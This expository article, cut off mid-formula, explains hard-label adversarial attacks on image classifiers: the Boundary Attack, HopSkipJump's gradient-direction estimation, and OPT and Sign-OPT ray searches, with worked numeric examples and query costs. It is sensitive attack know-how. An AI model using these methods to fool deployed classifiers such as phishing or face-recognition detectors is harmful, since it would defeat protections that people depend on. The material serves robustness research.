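# Hard-label gradient-estimation attacks on image classifiers and their adaptation to discrete inputs

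## What a hard-label attack can observe

A hard-label attack, often called a decision-based attack, finds inputs that a classifier gets wrong, using only the labels that the classifier returns. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "tiger cat". The input x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. The classifier usually computes scores F₁(x), …, F_m(x) for its m classes and returns the class c for which F_c(x) is largest. A small image from the research collection CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072. A photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, has d = 150,528 at the size most experiments use.

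An adversarial example is an input close to a correctly classified original that the classifier gives a wrong label, or a label chosen by the attacker. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe a neural network that recognises a tiger cat but labels it a bus after a slight change to the pixel values. The problem is older than deep networks, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to a 1988 paper and to work on spam filters in 2004. Two groups showed independently in 2013 that gradient methods find such inputs for neural networks, and NIST still lists building accurate classifiers that resist them as an open problem.

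An untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than the original one. A targeted attack must produce one particular label, which is much harder when there are many classes. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) moved away from an original image along directions derived from unrelated pictures and checked whether each path ever met a randomly chosen target class. This happened on 21% of paths for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on 0.5% for ImageNet.

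Two standard norms measure how close an altered image is to the original. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01, the ℓ∞ distortion is 0.01 and the ℓ2 distortion is about 0.55. Shifting a single number by 0.55 gives the same ℓ2 distortion but an ℓ∞ distortion 55 times as large. Some papers report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed distortion limit, while others report the smallest distortion it reaches.

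### Three levels of access

In the white-box setting, an attacker has access to the whole model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects each score. Few outsiders have this access. According to NIST, researchers study this setting mainly to test systems against the worst case and to evaluate proposed defences. In the score-based setting, the attacker can only submit inputs, but each query returns the scores. In the hard-label setting, each query returns only one label.

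The usual argument for the hard-label setting, that it is realistic, is only partly convincing. Brendel and colleagues wrote that deployed systems rarely reveal scores, but *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, found that most public prediction services return scores for a few of the most likely classes. When Brendel and colleagues demonstrated their attack on a commercial service, they had to withhold the service's scores from it. Some systems do return only labels. A face-recognition tool may return only "match" or "no match", and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical imaging and phone software, where privacy rules or limited resources lead developers to suppress the scores. As some evidence of what real attackers do, NIST cites a study of 4,600 images that a commercial phishing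 detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring, without optimisation.

This evidence suggests that a better argument for label-only attacks is that they are useful for measuring robustness. Some defences make a model's gradients useless but leave the model as fragile as before. Defensive distillation, a training method that pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, at first appeared to cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Later work showed that the gradients had vanished while the adversarial examples remained. Losing useful gradients does not affect an attack that uses only labels. Such an attack also works on classifiers that have no gradient, such as the decision trees that Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) attacked alongside neural networks in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box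 Attack*.

Access to more of the model's output does not guarantee a better attack. Suya and colleagues built an attack for the case where each query returns the top label and its score. It beat the previous best method for that case, but a hard-label attack that ignored the score mostly did better than both.

### Why a label has no slope to follow

An attacker who receives scores can imitate the white-box method by zeroth-order optimisation, which means minimising a function using only its values. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this as repeatedly estimating the gradient, choosing a direction from the estimate, and moving. A common estimate takes a random direction u and a small step μ, computes [f(x + μu) − f(x)]/μ, and multiplies u by the result. Averaging over many random directions makes the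 estimate steadier. The squared error of a single estimate grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, and a smaller μ does not remove it. Measuring every pixel separately avoids the randomness, but one such gradient takes 536,406 queries for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*).

With labels alone the method breaks down at the first step. To see why, it helps to write down what a label contains. Let x* be the original input. Following Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, define a margin S(x). For an untargeted attack, S(x) is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. For a targeted attack, it is the score of the target class minus the highest score among the rest. The input x is adversarial exactly when S(x) is positive.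 The attacker cannot observe S, but one query reveals its sign. This gives the label test φ:

φ(x) = +1 if S(x) > 0, and φ(x) = −1 otherwise.

Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and S(x) = x² − 0.36, so the label changes at x = 0.6. An attacker at x = 0.3 who can read S compares the values at 0.31 and 0.29 and gets (0.0961 − 0.36) − (0.0841 − 0.36) = 0.012. Dividing by the gap of 0.02 gives a slope of 0.6, which is positive, so the attacker should increase x. An attacker who can read only φ finds −1 at both points and estimates a slope of zero. The estimate is also zero at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The label is constant on each side of 0.6, so small steps that stay on one side don't show the attacker which way to move.

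At 0.6 itself, however, the label test gives +1 at 0.61 and −1 at 0.59, so the quotient is 2/0.02 = 100. A step ten times smaller would give 1,000, although the true slope of S at that point is 1.2. The size of the quotient is therefore uninformative, but its positive sign correctly indicates that the adversarial side lies towards larger x. An attacker can get a direction from labels only where a small step changes the label.

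Cheng and colleagues also note that replacing scores with labels in the loss function that white-box attacks minimise turns its smooth surface into flat steps. Finding the lowest step is then a combinatorial search, which is infeasible in thousands of dimensions.

### Finding the decision boundary

The attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖x − x*‖ over all x, subject to φ(x) = +1.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes, where S(x) = 0. The solution must lie on this boundary, because if an adversarial point had only adversarial points around it, the attacker could improve on it by moving it slightly towards x*. The best adversarial examples are therefore found where labels carry information, which is the main reason hard-label attacks work.

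The attacker has to get very close to the boundary before labels become useful. Suppose a point lies on the adversarial side, at distance h from a boundary that is flat nearby, and the attacker sends out probes of length δ in random directions. In many dimensions, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so few probes cross it. Chen and colleagues use the bound that at most (2/c)·exp(−c²/2) of them cross, where c is roughly √(d − 2)·h/δ and d is the number of input dimensions. For an ImageNet photograph, √(d − 2) is about 388. If h is a hundredth of δ, then c is about 3.9 and fewer than one probe in 3,000 crosses, so a batch of 100 probes would almost always return identical labels. If h is a thousandth of δ, about a third of the probes cross.

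Binary search gets the attacker this close at little cost. It needs the original x*, where φ = −1, and any image x̃ with φ(x̃) = +1, however different the two look. For a targeted attack x̃ can be an ordinary photograph from the target class. For an untargeted one the attacker can try images of random noise until one receives a different label. The search then works on the blends (1 − α)x* + αx̃:

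1. Start with a lower value α = 0, which gives the original, and an upper value α = 1, which gives the adversarial image.
2. Query the blend halfway between the two values. If it is adversarial, its α becomes the new upper value. If not, it becomes the new lower value.
3. Repeat until the gap is smaller than a chosen threshold, and return the blend at the upper value, which is always adversarial.

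For the ℓ∞ norm, Chen and colleagues replace the blend with a clip that keeps every pixel within a given distance of x*. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries reduce it to about a thousandth and twenty to about a millionth. For the ℓ2 norm, they set the threshold at d^(−3/2), so an ImageNet photograph needs 26 queries.

The search finds one point on a line where the label changes, but the line may cross the boundary several times, and this point may not be the crossing nearest to x*. When Cheng and colleagues first measure the boundary distance along a direction, they step outwards from x* in small equal increments until the label changes, and only then start halving the interval. This makes them more likely to find the nearest crossing, but it uses more queries. Either way, the boundary may be much closer in another direction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual attack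 as finding any adversarial image, searching back to the boundary, and spending the remaining queries on improving the direction. Methods differ mostly in how they improve the direction.

### Two early answers

Before the end of 2017, no effective label-only attack existed for deep networks that classify natural photographs. Such attacks existed for linear classifiers and some other classifiers with convex decision regions. An attacker could also train a surrogate model on the returned labels, but researchers had shown this to work only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

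The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in December 2017, is a random walk along the boundary. It starts from an adversarial image, takes a random step along a sphere centred on the original image x*, so that the distance to x* stays the same, and queries the label. If the label is still adversarial, it adds a small step towards x* and queries again. It keeps only moves that stay adversarial, then repeats the process.

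The attack uses the acceptance rate to set its step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the adversarial side. A much lower rate suggests that the boundary curves within the step, so the attack shortens the step. If the rate is one half or more, the attack lengthens it. The attack adjusts the step towards x* by a similar rule, and the walk has converged when that step shrinks to zero.

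On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack's median squared ℓ2 distortion per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, between those of two white-box attacks, DeepFool (0.75 × 10⁻⁷) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (2.2 × 10⁻⁷). But it used about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 evaluations of the network and 37 of its gradient. Running the walk to convergence takes those 1.2 million queries, but reaching a change too small to notice takes far fewer. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat in an image that the network still labelled as a Dalmatian.

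Chen and colleagues attribute part of the waste to how the walk handles failed steps. It returns to its previous point and discards the answer, even though the failed query has shown that the boundary lies between two known points. At an acceptance rate near one half, the walk discards the answers to about half of its sideways queries. HopSkipJump uses the answers from both successful and failed queries to estimate the gradient direction.

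Ilyas and colleagues took another route in 2018 and built a substitute for the missing score. They make 50 copies of the current image, add a little random noise to each (at most 0.001 per pixel value), and query them all. The share of copies that receive the target label serves as the score. An image well inside the target region keeps its label under almost any such noise, while an image at the edge loses it in some of the copies. (If the classifier returns a ranked list of labels, the method can use the rank of the target label as well.)

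In the one-number example, the share is 0 until x comes within the noise radius μ of 0.6, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.6 + μ. The noise replaces the label's sudden jump with a gradual rise, whose slope zeroth-order optimisation can estimate. The share is constant outside this interval of width 2μ, so the attack has to stay near the boundary too. It starts from an image of the target class, then alternates between moving the image as close to x* as it can without losing the target label and raising the proxy score so that it can move the image closer again.

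Against an ImageNet classifier, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, this attack reached the target label for 90% of 100 test images, using a median of 2.7 million queries. With full scores, the same group succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries, so losing the scores increased the median more than 200-fold. Much of the increase comes from the proxy, because each proxy value takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate takes 50 values, for a total of 2,500 queries per step. Yuan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, compare targeted attacks limited to between 500 and 5,000 queries. Even the highest limit would allow only two gradient estimates of this kind.

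## How HopSkipJump estimates the gradient direction

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, estimates the gradient direction without a substitute for the missing score. It takes an image almost on the decision boundary and queries the classifier on about 100 slightly changed copies. It then adds up the changes in the adversarial copies and subtracts the changes in the others. The result points roughly along the gradient direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary and leads to the adversarial side. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues still named HopSkipJump as a canonical method for estimating this direction.

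### One iteration

Iteration t starts from the original image x* and some adversarial image x̃. For the ℓ2 norm, it runs as follows:

1. **Search.** Run a binary search on the line between x̃ and x*, and keep the last adversarial point. Call it x_t.
2. **Probe.** Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1. Query x_t + δu_b for every one of them, where δ = ‖x̃ − x*‖/d.
3. **Average.** Compute (1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b, and divide the result by its own length to get a direction v.
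4. **Step.** Query x_t + ξv, with ξ = ‖x_t − x*‖/√t. If this point is not adversarial, halve ξ and query again, until it is.
5. **Repeat.** Use the new point as x̃. The next binary search projects it back towards x* until it reaches the boundary.

The halving in step 4 always ends, because x_t is itself adversarial and a short enough step from it stays on the adversarial side. This matters because the next binary search must start from an adversarial point. The attack also clips every image to the permitted range of pixel values.

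The average in step 3 resembles the zeroth-order estimate for scores, but it isn't divided by the step length because only the sign of each answer is informative. The probes do not depend on one another, so the attacker can submit them in a batch, whereas the Boundary Attack has to wait for each answer before choosing its next move. Chen and colleagues count this difference as an advantage of HopSkipJump in running time as well as in queries.

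For the ℓ∞ norm, the attack replaces v with the sign of each entry of the average, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount ξ. This suits a norm that measures only the largest change, and Chen and colleagues chose this update because it converged faster in practice. The attack then moves back towards x* using the clip from the ℓ∞ binary search instead of the straight line.

### An example in the plane

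Two dimensions are enough to follow an iteration by hand. Let S(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 5 and x* = (0, 0). The boundary is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, and its closest point to x* is (1, 2), at a distance of √5, or about 2.24. Suppose that the binary search has ended at (5, 0), which is on the boundary at a distance of 5. In place of random directions, send four probes along the axes, with δ = 0.1:

| Probe | S | φ | φu |
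|---|---|---|---|
| (5.1, 0) | 0.1 | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (4.9, 0) | −0.1 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (5, 0.1) | 0.2 | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (5, −0.1) | −0.2 | −1 | (0, 1) |

The attacker sees only the column for φ. The two probes that land on the wrong side are as useful as the others, because the minus sign reverses their directions. The average of the last column is (0.5, 0.5), while the true gradient is (1, 2). The cosine of the angle between them is 3/√10, or about 0.95. The estimate is slightly off because S changes twice as fast along x₂ as along x₁, and the attacker cannot tell this from the labels.

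With t = 1, the step has length 5 and leads to about (8.54, 3.54). This point is adversarial, so the attack doesn't halve the step. Moving back towards x* until S = 0 gives about (2.73, 1.13). One iteration has reduced the distance to x* from 5 to 2.96, and the smallest possible distance is 2.24.

If the attacker used the same four probes every time, the estimate would always be (0.5, 0.5). The search would then converge to (5/3, 5/3), at a distance of 2.36, because from that point the step and the return run along the same line. Using more directions reduces the error, and eight probes spaced evenly around the circle give a cosine of 0.997. HopSkipJump draws new random directions in each iteration, so errors of this kind mostly cancel over time.

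### Why the average points along the gradient

Near a boundary point x_t, where S = 0, a probe has the value

S(x_t + δu) = δ ∇S·u + a remainder of at most ½Lδ².

Here ∇S is the gradient of S at x_t, and L is a constant such that the gradient changes by at most Lr between two points a distance r apart. If S is linear, the boundary is flat and L is zero. The first term depends on how far the probe moves along the gradient, and the remainder comes from curvature. The first term determines the label whenever it is larger in magnitude than the remainder, which happens if ∇S·u is above ½Lδ or below −½Lδ.

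Chen and colleagues use this to divide the sphere of possible directions into three parts. Every probe is adversarial in a cap around the gradient direction, and none is in the opposite cap. The third part is a thin band around the equator, where curvature can produce either label. Within each cap, the sideways components of the directions cancel on average, because directions that lean to opposite sides are equally likely. The average direction in the first cap therefore points along the gradient. The average in the opposite cap points against it, but the factor φ = −1 reverses it, so the contributions of both caps add up. Only the band can turn the overall average away from the gradient direction.

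As δ shrinks, so does the band. If p is the chance that a random direction falls into it, the band can shift the expected average by at most 3p. Comparing this with the contribution of the caps gives the theorem:

cos ∠(expected estimate, ∇S) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

The factor d² arises because most random directions in high dimensions lie close to the equator. The share of directions that fall in a band of fixed width therefore grows like √d. A typical direction also has a component of only about 1/√d along the gradient, so the contribution of the caps shrinks. The ratio of the error to this contribution grows like δd, and the bound contains its square. To keep the bias from growing with the size of the image, δ has to shrink like 1/d.

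Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, later improved the constant from 9/8 to 1/2 and extended the result to points slightly off the boundary. The constant matters when the attack is still far from x*, because with δ = ‖x̃ − x*‖/d the bound depends on the distance to x* instead of the dimension. Suppose the gradient can change by a tenth of its length per unit of distance. At a distance of 10 from x*, the original bound is −0.125, which gives no useful guarantee, while the improved bound is 0.5. At a distance of 2, the bounds are 0.955 and 0.98.

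Both theorems assume that S has a smooth gradient. But the margin S contains a maximum over classes, so it has kinks where two classes tie, and many networks introduce further kinks. Zhang and colleagues note that the assumption extends to such points with a generalised gradient, but they work with differentiable functions for simplicity.

### Choosing the length of the probes

The binary search leaves a gap to the boundary, so HopSkipJump needs a δ large enough for its probes to cross it. If the bias bound were the only consideration, the best δ would be the smallest that a computer can represent, as in ordinary numerical differentiation.

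Chen and colleagues therefore choose δ together with the threshold of the binary search. With the ℓ2 threshold of d^(−3/2), the point x_t is at most d^(−3/2)·‖x̃ − x*‖ from the boundary. A probe of length δ = ‖x̃ − x*‖/d typically moves δ/√d perpendicular to the boundary, which equals this maximum distance. Even when x_t is that far away, about 16% of the probes cross a nearly flat boundary, whatever the size of the image.

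For the ℓ∞ norm the threshold is d^(−2), so one search on an ImageNet photograph takes 35 queries instead of 26. With these choices, the number of queries in the binary search grows only logarithmically with d, but the number of probes needed for an estimate of given accuracy grows in proportion to d. Chen and colleagues' remark that the number of queries grows only logarithmically is therefore true only of the binary search.

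### Subtracting the mean label

When x_t lies a little inside the adversarial region, more probes return +1 than −1. The plain average then contains many random directions with a plus sign and few with a minus sign to offset them. This does not change the expected direction, but it adds noise. HopSkipJump corrects for it by computing the mean label m of the batch and subtracting it:

(1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(x_t + δu_b) − m) u_b.

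Suppose that 84 of 100 probes are adversarial and 16 are not, which is close to the worst case above. The mean label is 0.68. Subtracting it from each label gives each of the 84 directions a weight of 0.32 and each of the 16 a weight of −1.68. The 16 probes that crossed the boundary now have the same total weight in absolute value, 26.88, as the other 84.

Chen and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the variance of the estimate when the mean label differs from zero by more than an amount of order 1/√B. For 100 probes, their proof guarantees a reduction if the split is more uneven than about 60 to 40. Their formula for the size of the reduction is unreliable because the theorem codes the labels as +1 and −1 while its proof codes them as 1 and 0. Reworking the proof with +1 and −1 shows that the variance falls by a fraction of roughly m². In the example this is 46%, about the same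 reduction as raising the number of probes from 100 to 186. At an even split the correction has almost no effect.

### How accurate one batch is

The bias theorem describes the average over infinitely many probes, but an attacker with 100 probes wants to know how close a single estimate from them comes to the gradient direction. The usual measure is again the cosine of the angle between the two, which *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) calls a natural way to assess accuracy. A cosine of 1 means the directions agree, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

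Chen and colleagues give no formula for this, but a short original calculation supplies one for a flat boundary and a point exactly on it:

- *Along the gradient.* A random direction in d dimensions has a component along the gradient that is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. On a flat boundary, φ equals the sign of this component, so each product φu contributes its absolute value. The mean of that is √(2/(πd)).
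- *Sideways.* The sideways part of each product has a length close to 1 and a random direction. The average of B such parts has a length of about 1/√B.

Dividing the first by the length of the whole estimate gives

cosine ≈ √(2/(πd)) / √(2/(πd) + 1/B) = √(2B / (2B + πd)).

With B = 100, the cosine is about 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and about 0.02 for an ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528). A cosine of 0.02 corresponds to an angle of almost 89 degrees.

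Two published results support the formula. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derived an estimate for classifiers with random labels. When the labels are not random and the point lies on the boundary, it reduces to the formula above with d − 1 in place of d. They compared it with simulated draws for values of B and d between 10 and 10,000. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, proved that if the probes are all perpendicular to one another, the expected cosine approaches c√(B/d) as δ shrinks, where c depends on the dimension and lies between 2/π and 1. They also arrive at an expected cosine of about 0.02 for 100 probes on an ImageNet photograph.

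The estimate improves slowly as probes are added. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 between the estimate and the true gradient takes πd/6 probes, where d is the input dimension. That is about 1,600 probes for CIFAR-10 and 79,000 for ImageNet. For a cosine of 0.9, an ImageNet attack would need about a million probes in a single iteration.

### Why such weak estimates still make progress

On ImageNet, an estimate from 100 probes is about 89 degrees away from the gradient, but it is much better than a random guess. A single random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.0026 with the gradient and is as likely to point away from the adversarial side as towards it. The estimate's cosine is eight times as large, and this factor is the same for any large d. On a flat boundary, the estimate also always points towards the adversarial side, because every product φu in the average does.

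The projection back towards x* then turns a small gain into a large one. Suppose an attack on ImageNet has reached a boundary point at distance 50 from x*, while the nearest point of the boundary, again assumed to be flat, is at distance 1. The step in the first iteration has length 50. With a cosine of 0.02, it moves the image 1 unit perpendicular to the boundary and almost 50 units sideways.

The sideways movement has a random direction, so it is nearly at right angles to the line from x* to the image. By Pythagoras, the new distance from x* is about √(50² + 50²), or 71. Measured perpendicular to the boundary, however, the image's distance from x* has doubled from 1 unit to 2. To return to the boundary, the projection has to halve the whole difference between the image and x*, which reduces the distance from 71 to about 35, below the 50 at which the iteration began.

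This works because the starting point is so poor. From a point at a distance of 2 from x*, when the nearest boundary point is at a distance of 1, a full-length step with the same cosine would increase the distance to about 2.7. The attack therefore needs shorter steps and better estimates as it proceeds, so at iteration t HopSkipJump scales the step by 1/√t and the number of probes by √t. By iteration 50, a batch has 707 probes and a cosine of about 0.055 on ImageNet, and the step is about a seventh of the distance to x*. Such an iteration would reduce a distance of 2 to about 1.997, which is less than 0.2%.

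These figures also come from the flat-boundary calculation, not from an experiment, and real boundaries are curved. But they are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

### Tests of the settings

The theory does not establish how much the exact settings matter. Chen and colleagues tested them by attacking a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using the ℓ2 norm and a random sample of images.

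The first test in the HopSkipJump paper compared ways of choosing the step length. The rule ‖x_t − x*‖/√t reduced the distortion fastest. Dividing by t, or not dividing at all, made the attack slightly slower. A grid search, which tries many lengths and keeps the best, used extra queries at first but eventually improved at a similar rate. Constant steps of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 did worse. All versions halved any step that left the adversarial side, which limited the harm from a poor rule. The paper's convergence theorem covers steps that shrink like t^(−q) with q strictly between ½ and 1. This range just excludes the square root, so choosing it is as much a practical decision as a theoretical one.

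The second test measured the quality of the estimates by computing the cosine between each estimate and the network's true gradient, which an attacker cannot see. The researchers did this every ten iterations up to the 60th, and varied δ from a hundredth of their proposed value to 100 times that value. The proposed value gave the highest cosine on average. Subtracting the mean label improved the estimates further, most when δ was badly chosen and the labels were very uneven. However, the proposed value in this test is ten times the one in the algorithm, so the test does not show that the algorithm's δ is the best.

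Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found δ to be much less critical. When they increased it by several orders of magnitude on classifiers with fixed labels, the final distortion barely changed. Part of the disagreement is probably because they loosened the binary search in proportion to δ, so the probes never became too short for the gap that the search left. The final distortion can also stay the same even if the individual estimates get somewhat worse.

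Theory offers another reason why longer probes do little harm. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, proved bounds for a general family of estimators that includes a version of HopSkipJump's with perpendicular probes. For that version, the expected cosine is at most c√(B/d), and curvature reduces it by no more than the factor

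2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1, where w = Lδ/(2‖∇S‖).

This factor stays close to 1 as long as w is small compared with 1/√d. A single batch can therefore use a δ of order 1/√d, while the bias theorem requires order 1/d. For an ImageNet photograph, these two sizes differ by a factor of 388. The bias theorem is stricter because it concerns the average of infinitely many probes, which has no random error, only bias. With 100 probes, the random error is so large that some extra bias makes little difference.

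The number of probes per iteration also matters less than one might expect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's default number by factors from 1 to 5. Larger batches made each iteration more effective, but the distortion after a given total number of queries stayed about the same. A likely reason is that, in the flat-boundary calculation, the squared cosine grows in proportion to B while B is small compared with d. If the attacker also adjusts the step to suit the estimate, the relative gain from one iteration grows at the same rate. Doubling the batch then doubles both the gain from an iteration and the number of queries it uses.

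### Iterations in a query budget

HopSkipJump uses almost all of its queries for probes. Chen and colleagues use 100√t probes in iteration t, which grows from 100 in the first iteration to 707 in the fiftieth and totals about 23,900 over 50 iterations. For the ℓ2 norm on ImageNet, 50 binary searches at 26 queries each add 1,300, and testing the 50 steps adds at least 50 more. The total is about 25,250, so the limit of 25,000 queries per image in Chen and colleagues' main experiments allows roughly 50 iterations. The software library HEART, which includes a version of the attack, also defaults to 50 iterations and 100 initial probes.

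With a smaller query budget, the attack completes far fewer iterations, because even the first uses at least 127 queries on ImageNet. Under the query limits in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, it can complete 16 iterations with 5,000 queries but only three with 500, and those three leave almost no queries for finding the first adversarial image.

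## How OPT and Sign-OPT search for the nearest boundary

HopSkipJump moves a point along the decision boundary and pulls it back towards x* after every step. OPT, which Cheng and colleagues published a year earlier, in 2018, instead sends a ray out from x* and measures how far along it the label changes. It then turns the ray towards directions in which this distance is shorter. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) eliminated most of the queries this required by checking only whether a turn makes the distance longer or shorter.

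### A direction as the unknown

For a direction θ, which can be any non-zero vector, the boundary distance is

g(θ) = inf {λ > 0 : φ(x* + λθ/‖θ‖) = +1}.

The infimum, written inf, is the distance at which adversarial points first begin on the ray. If the ray never meets one, g(θ) is infinite by convention. The attacker's problem becomes

minimise g(θ) over all θ ≠ 0.

The solution is the same as before, because every adversarial image lies on some ray from x*. The best direction θ gives the adversarial example x* + g(θ)θ/‖θ‖. But there is no longer a constraint, and the objective g is a real number that usually changes only slightly when the ray turns slightly. The attacker can therefore estimate the slope of g with any zeroth-order method and follow it.

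The line from the HopSkipJump example makes this concrete. With x* = (0, 0) and S(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 5, a ray reaches the boundary at

g(θ) = 5‖θ‖/(θ₁ + 2θ₂),

provided that θ₁ + 2θ₂ is positive. The distance is 5 along (1, 0), 2.36 along (1, 1) and 2.24 along (1, 2), which is the minimum. Along (−1, 0) it is infinite. Doubling θ leaves g unchanged, because only the direction counts.

### Where g jumps

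Cheng and colleagues describe g as usually continuous and illustrate this with three classifiers in two dimensions, including a decision-tree model. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* later showed that g has a gradient at θ if g(θ) is finite, the margin S has a continuous gradient, and S is changing along the ray where the ray meets the boundary. The last condition fails when the ray only grazes an adversarial region.

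We can see what happens then by adding a second adversarial region to the example, a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, −1). The ray along (1, −0.01) enters the disc at a distance of 2.77. The ray along (1, 0.01) just misses the disc and reaches the line at a distance of 4.90. Turning the ray by little more than one degree therefore raises g by 77%. An attack that starts on the upper ray and follows the slope of g downhill will end at (1, 2), at a distance of 2.24, missing the closer point on the disc, at a distance of 2.16 from x*.

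Infinite values are mostly a problem for targeted attacks. According to *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021), moving far enough in any direction leaves the original class, although in practice the limited range of pixel values can end a ray before it does. In a targeted attack, a ray may never reach the target class however far it extends, which is why *RayS* (2020), an attack that minimises g without estimating any gradient, handles only untargeted attacks.

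Even an image of the target class may not give a ray that reaches that class. Yuan and colleagues took images from the target class and kept only the sign of each pixel's difference from the original, as RayS-style searches require. The resulting rays reached the target class in 39% of cases on CIFAR-10, 12% on the similar 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, and 10% on ImageNet. OPT and Sign-OPT avoid this problem for their first ray because they keep the full difference x̃ − x*. That ray passes through the target image x̃, so its boundary distance is finite.

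### Measuring g with labels

No single query returns g(θ), so the attacker has to search for it. The first measurement combines the coarse outward search and the binary search described earlier. If the ray passes through a known adversarial image, the coarse search stops at that image or before it.

Later measurements are cheaper, because the attacker already knows the distance v along a similar ray. OPT then searches locally:

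1. Query the point at distance v along the new ray.
2. If it is adversarial, reduce the distance by 1% at a time until the label returns to the original. If it is not, increase the distance by 1% at a time until the label becomes adversarial.
3. Run a binary search between the last two distances, down to a tolerance ε.

Suppose θ = (1, 0), where g = 5, and the attacker changes it to (1, 0.1). The new value of g is 5√1.01/1.2, or about 4.19. To find it, the attacker first queries the new ray at distance 5 and gets an adversarial label. The attacker then reduces the distance by 1% at a time until the label is no longer adversarial, which happens at the eighteenth reduction, at distance 4.17. Ten steps of binary search between 4.17 and 5 then locate the boundary to within 0.001. This takes 29 queries in total.

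A smaller change in direction needs a shorter search. If the change along x₂ is only 0.005, g falls to 4.951, and the same procedure takes eight queries. But the attacker estimates the slope from the difference between two values of g, and errors in those values matter more when the change is small. If each value can be off by ε and the change has size β, the estimated slope can be off by 2ε/β. With ε = 0.001, this is 0.02 for a change of 0.1 and 0.4 for a change of 0.005. The attacker therefore has to tighten the tolerance as the changes get smaller, and each tenfold tightening takes three or four extra queries.

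### OPT's update

OPT minimises g with the randomised gradient-free method, which applies the random-direction estimate described earlier for scores to g. For a random vector u from a normal distribution, the estimate is

[g(θ + βu) − g(θ)]/β · u.

Cheng and colleagues found that gradient estimates from a single random vector were very noisy on images, so they averaged the estimates from 20 random vectors, with β = 0.005. The attack then subtracts η times this average from θ. In their tests, this worked better than changing one coordinate at a time.

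The theory uses a constant step size η. In practice, OPT chooses η by a backtracking line search, which tries different step sizes and picks one based on the resulting values of g. This takes additional queries but makes the attack more stable and removes the need to tune η by hand.

In the example, with a change of 0.1 along x₂, the measured slope is (4.19 − 5)/0.1, or about −8.1. The true slope at (1, 0) is −10, and the estimate differs because 0.1 is a fairly large change. With β = 0.005 the estimate would be −9.9. Subtracting η(0, −8.1) from θ gives (1, 8.1η), so the ray turns upwards, towards the nearest boundary point. With η = 0.1 the boundary distance falls from 5 to about 2.46, and with η near 0.25 the ray points almost exactly at the nearest point.

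OPT's weakness is that measuring a single value of g typically takes tens of queries. One gradient estimate needs 20 new values, so the attacker makes several hundred queries before the ray changes direction.

### One query for the sign

Sign-OPT gives up the size of each change and keeps its sign. To find out whether g rises or falls, the attacker does not have to measure it again. It is enough to look at the new ray at the old distance:

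sign(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) = −φ(x* + g(θ)(θ + βu)/‖θ + βu‖).

If this point is adversarial, the boundary along the new ray is closer than before and g has fallen, but if the point still has the original label, g has risen. In the example, the point at distance 5 along (1, 0.1) is about (4.975, 0.498). S is about 0.97 there, so the label is adversarial. After one query the attacker knows that g has fallen below 5. OPT needed 29 queries to find that it had fallen to 4.19.

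An adversarial label proves that g has not risen, because adversarial points on the new ray begin at or before the old distance. The original label only suggests that g has risen, since the ray may already have passed through a separate adversarial region. In the example with the disc, turning the ray from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) reduces g from 4.90 to 2.77. But the point at distance 4.90 on the new ray lies between the disc and the line, where the label is the original one, so the test wrongly indicates a rise. OPT's local search fails in the same way, because it also starts at 4.90, and it would return the line's distance of 5.10.

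Sign-OPT applies the test to Q random vectors and averages them with their signs:

ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign(g(θ + βu_q) − g(θ)) u_q.

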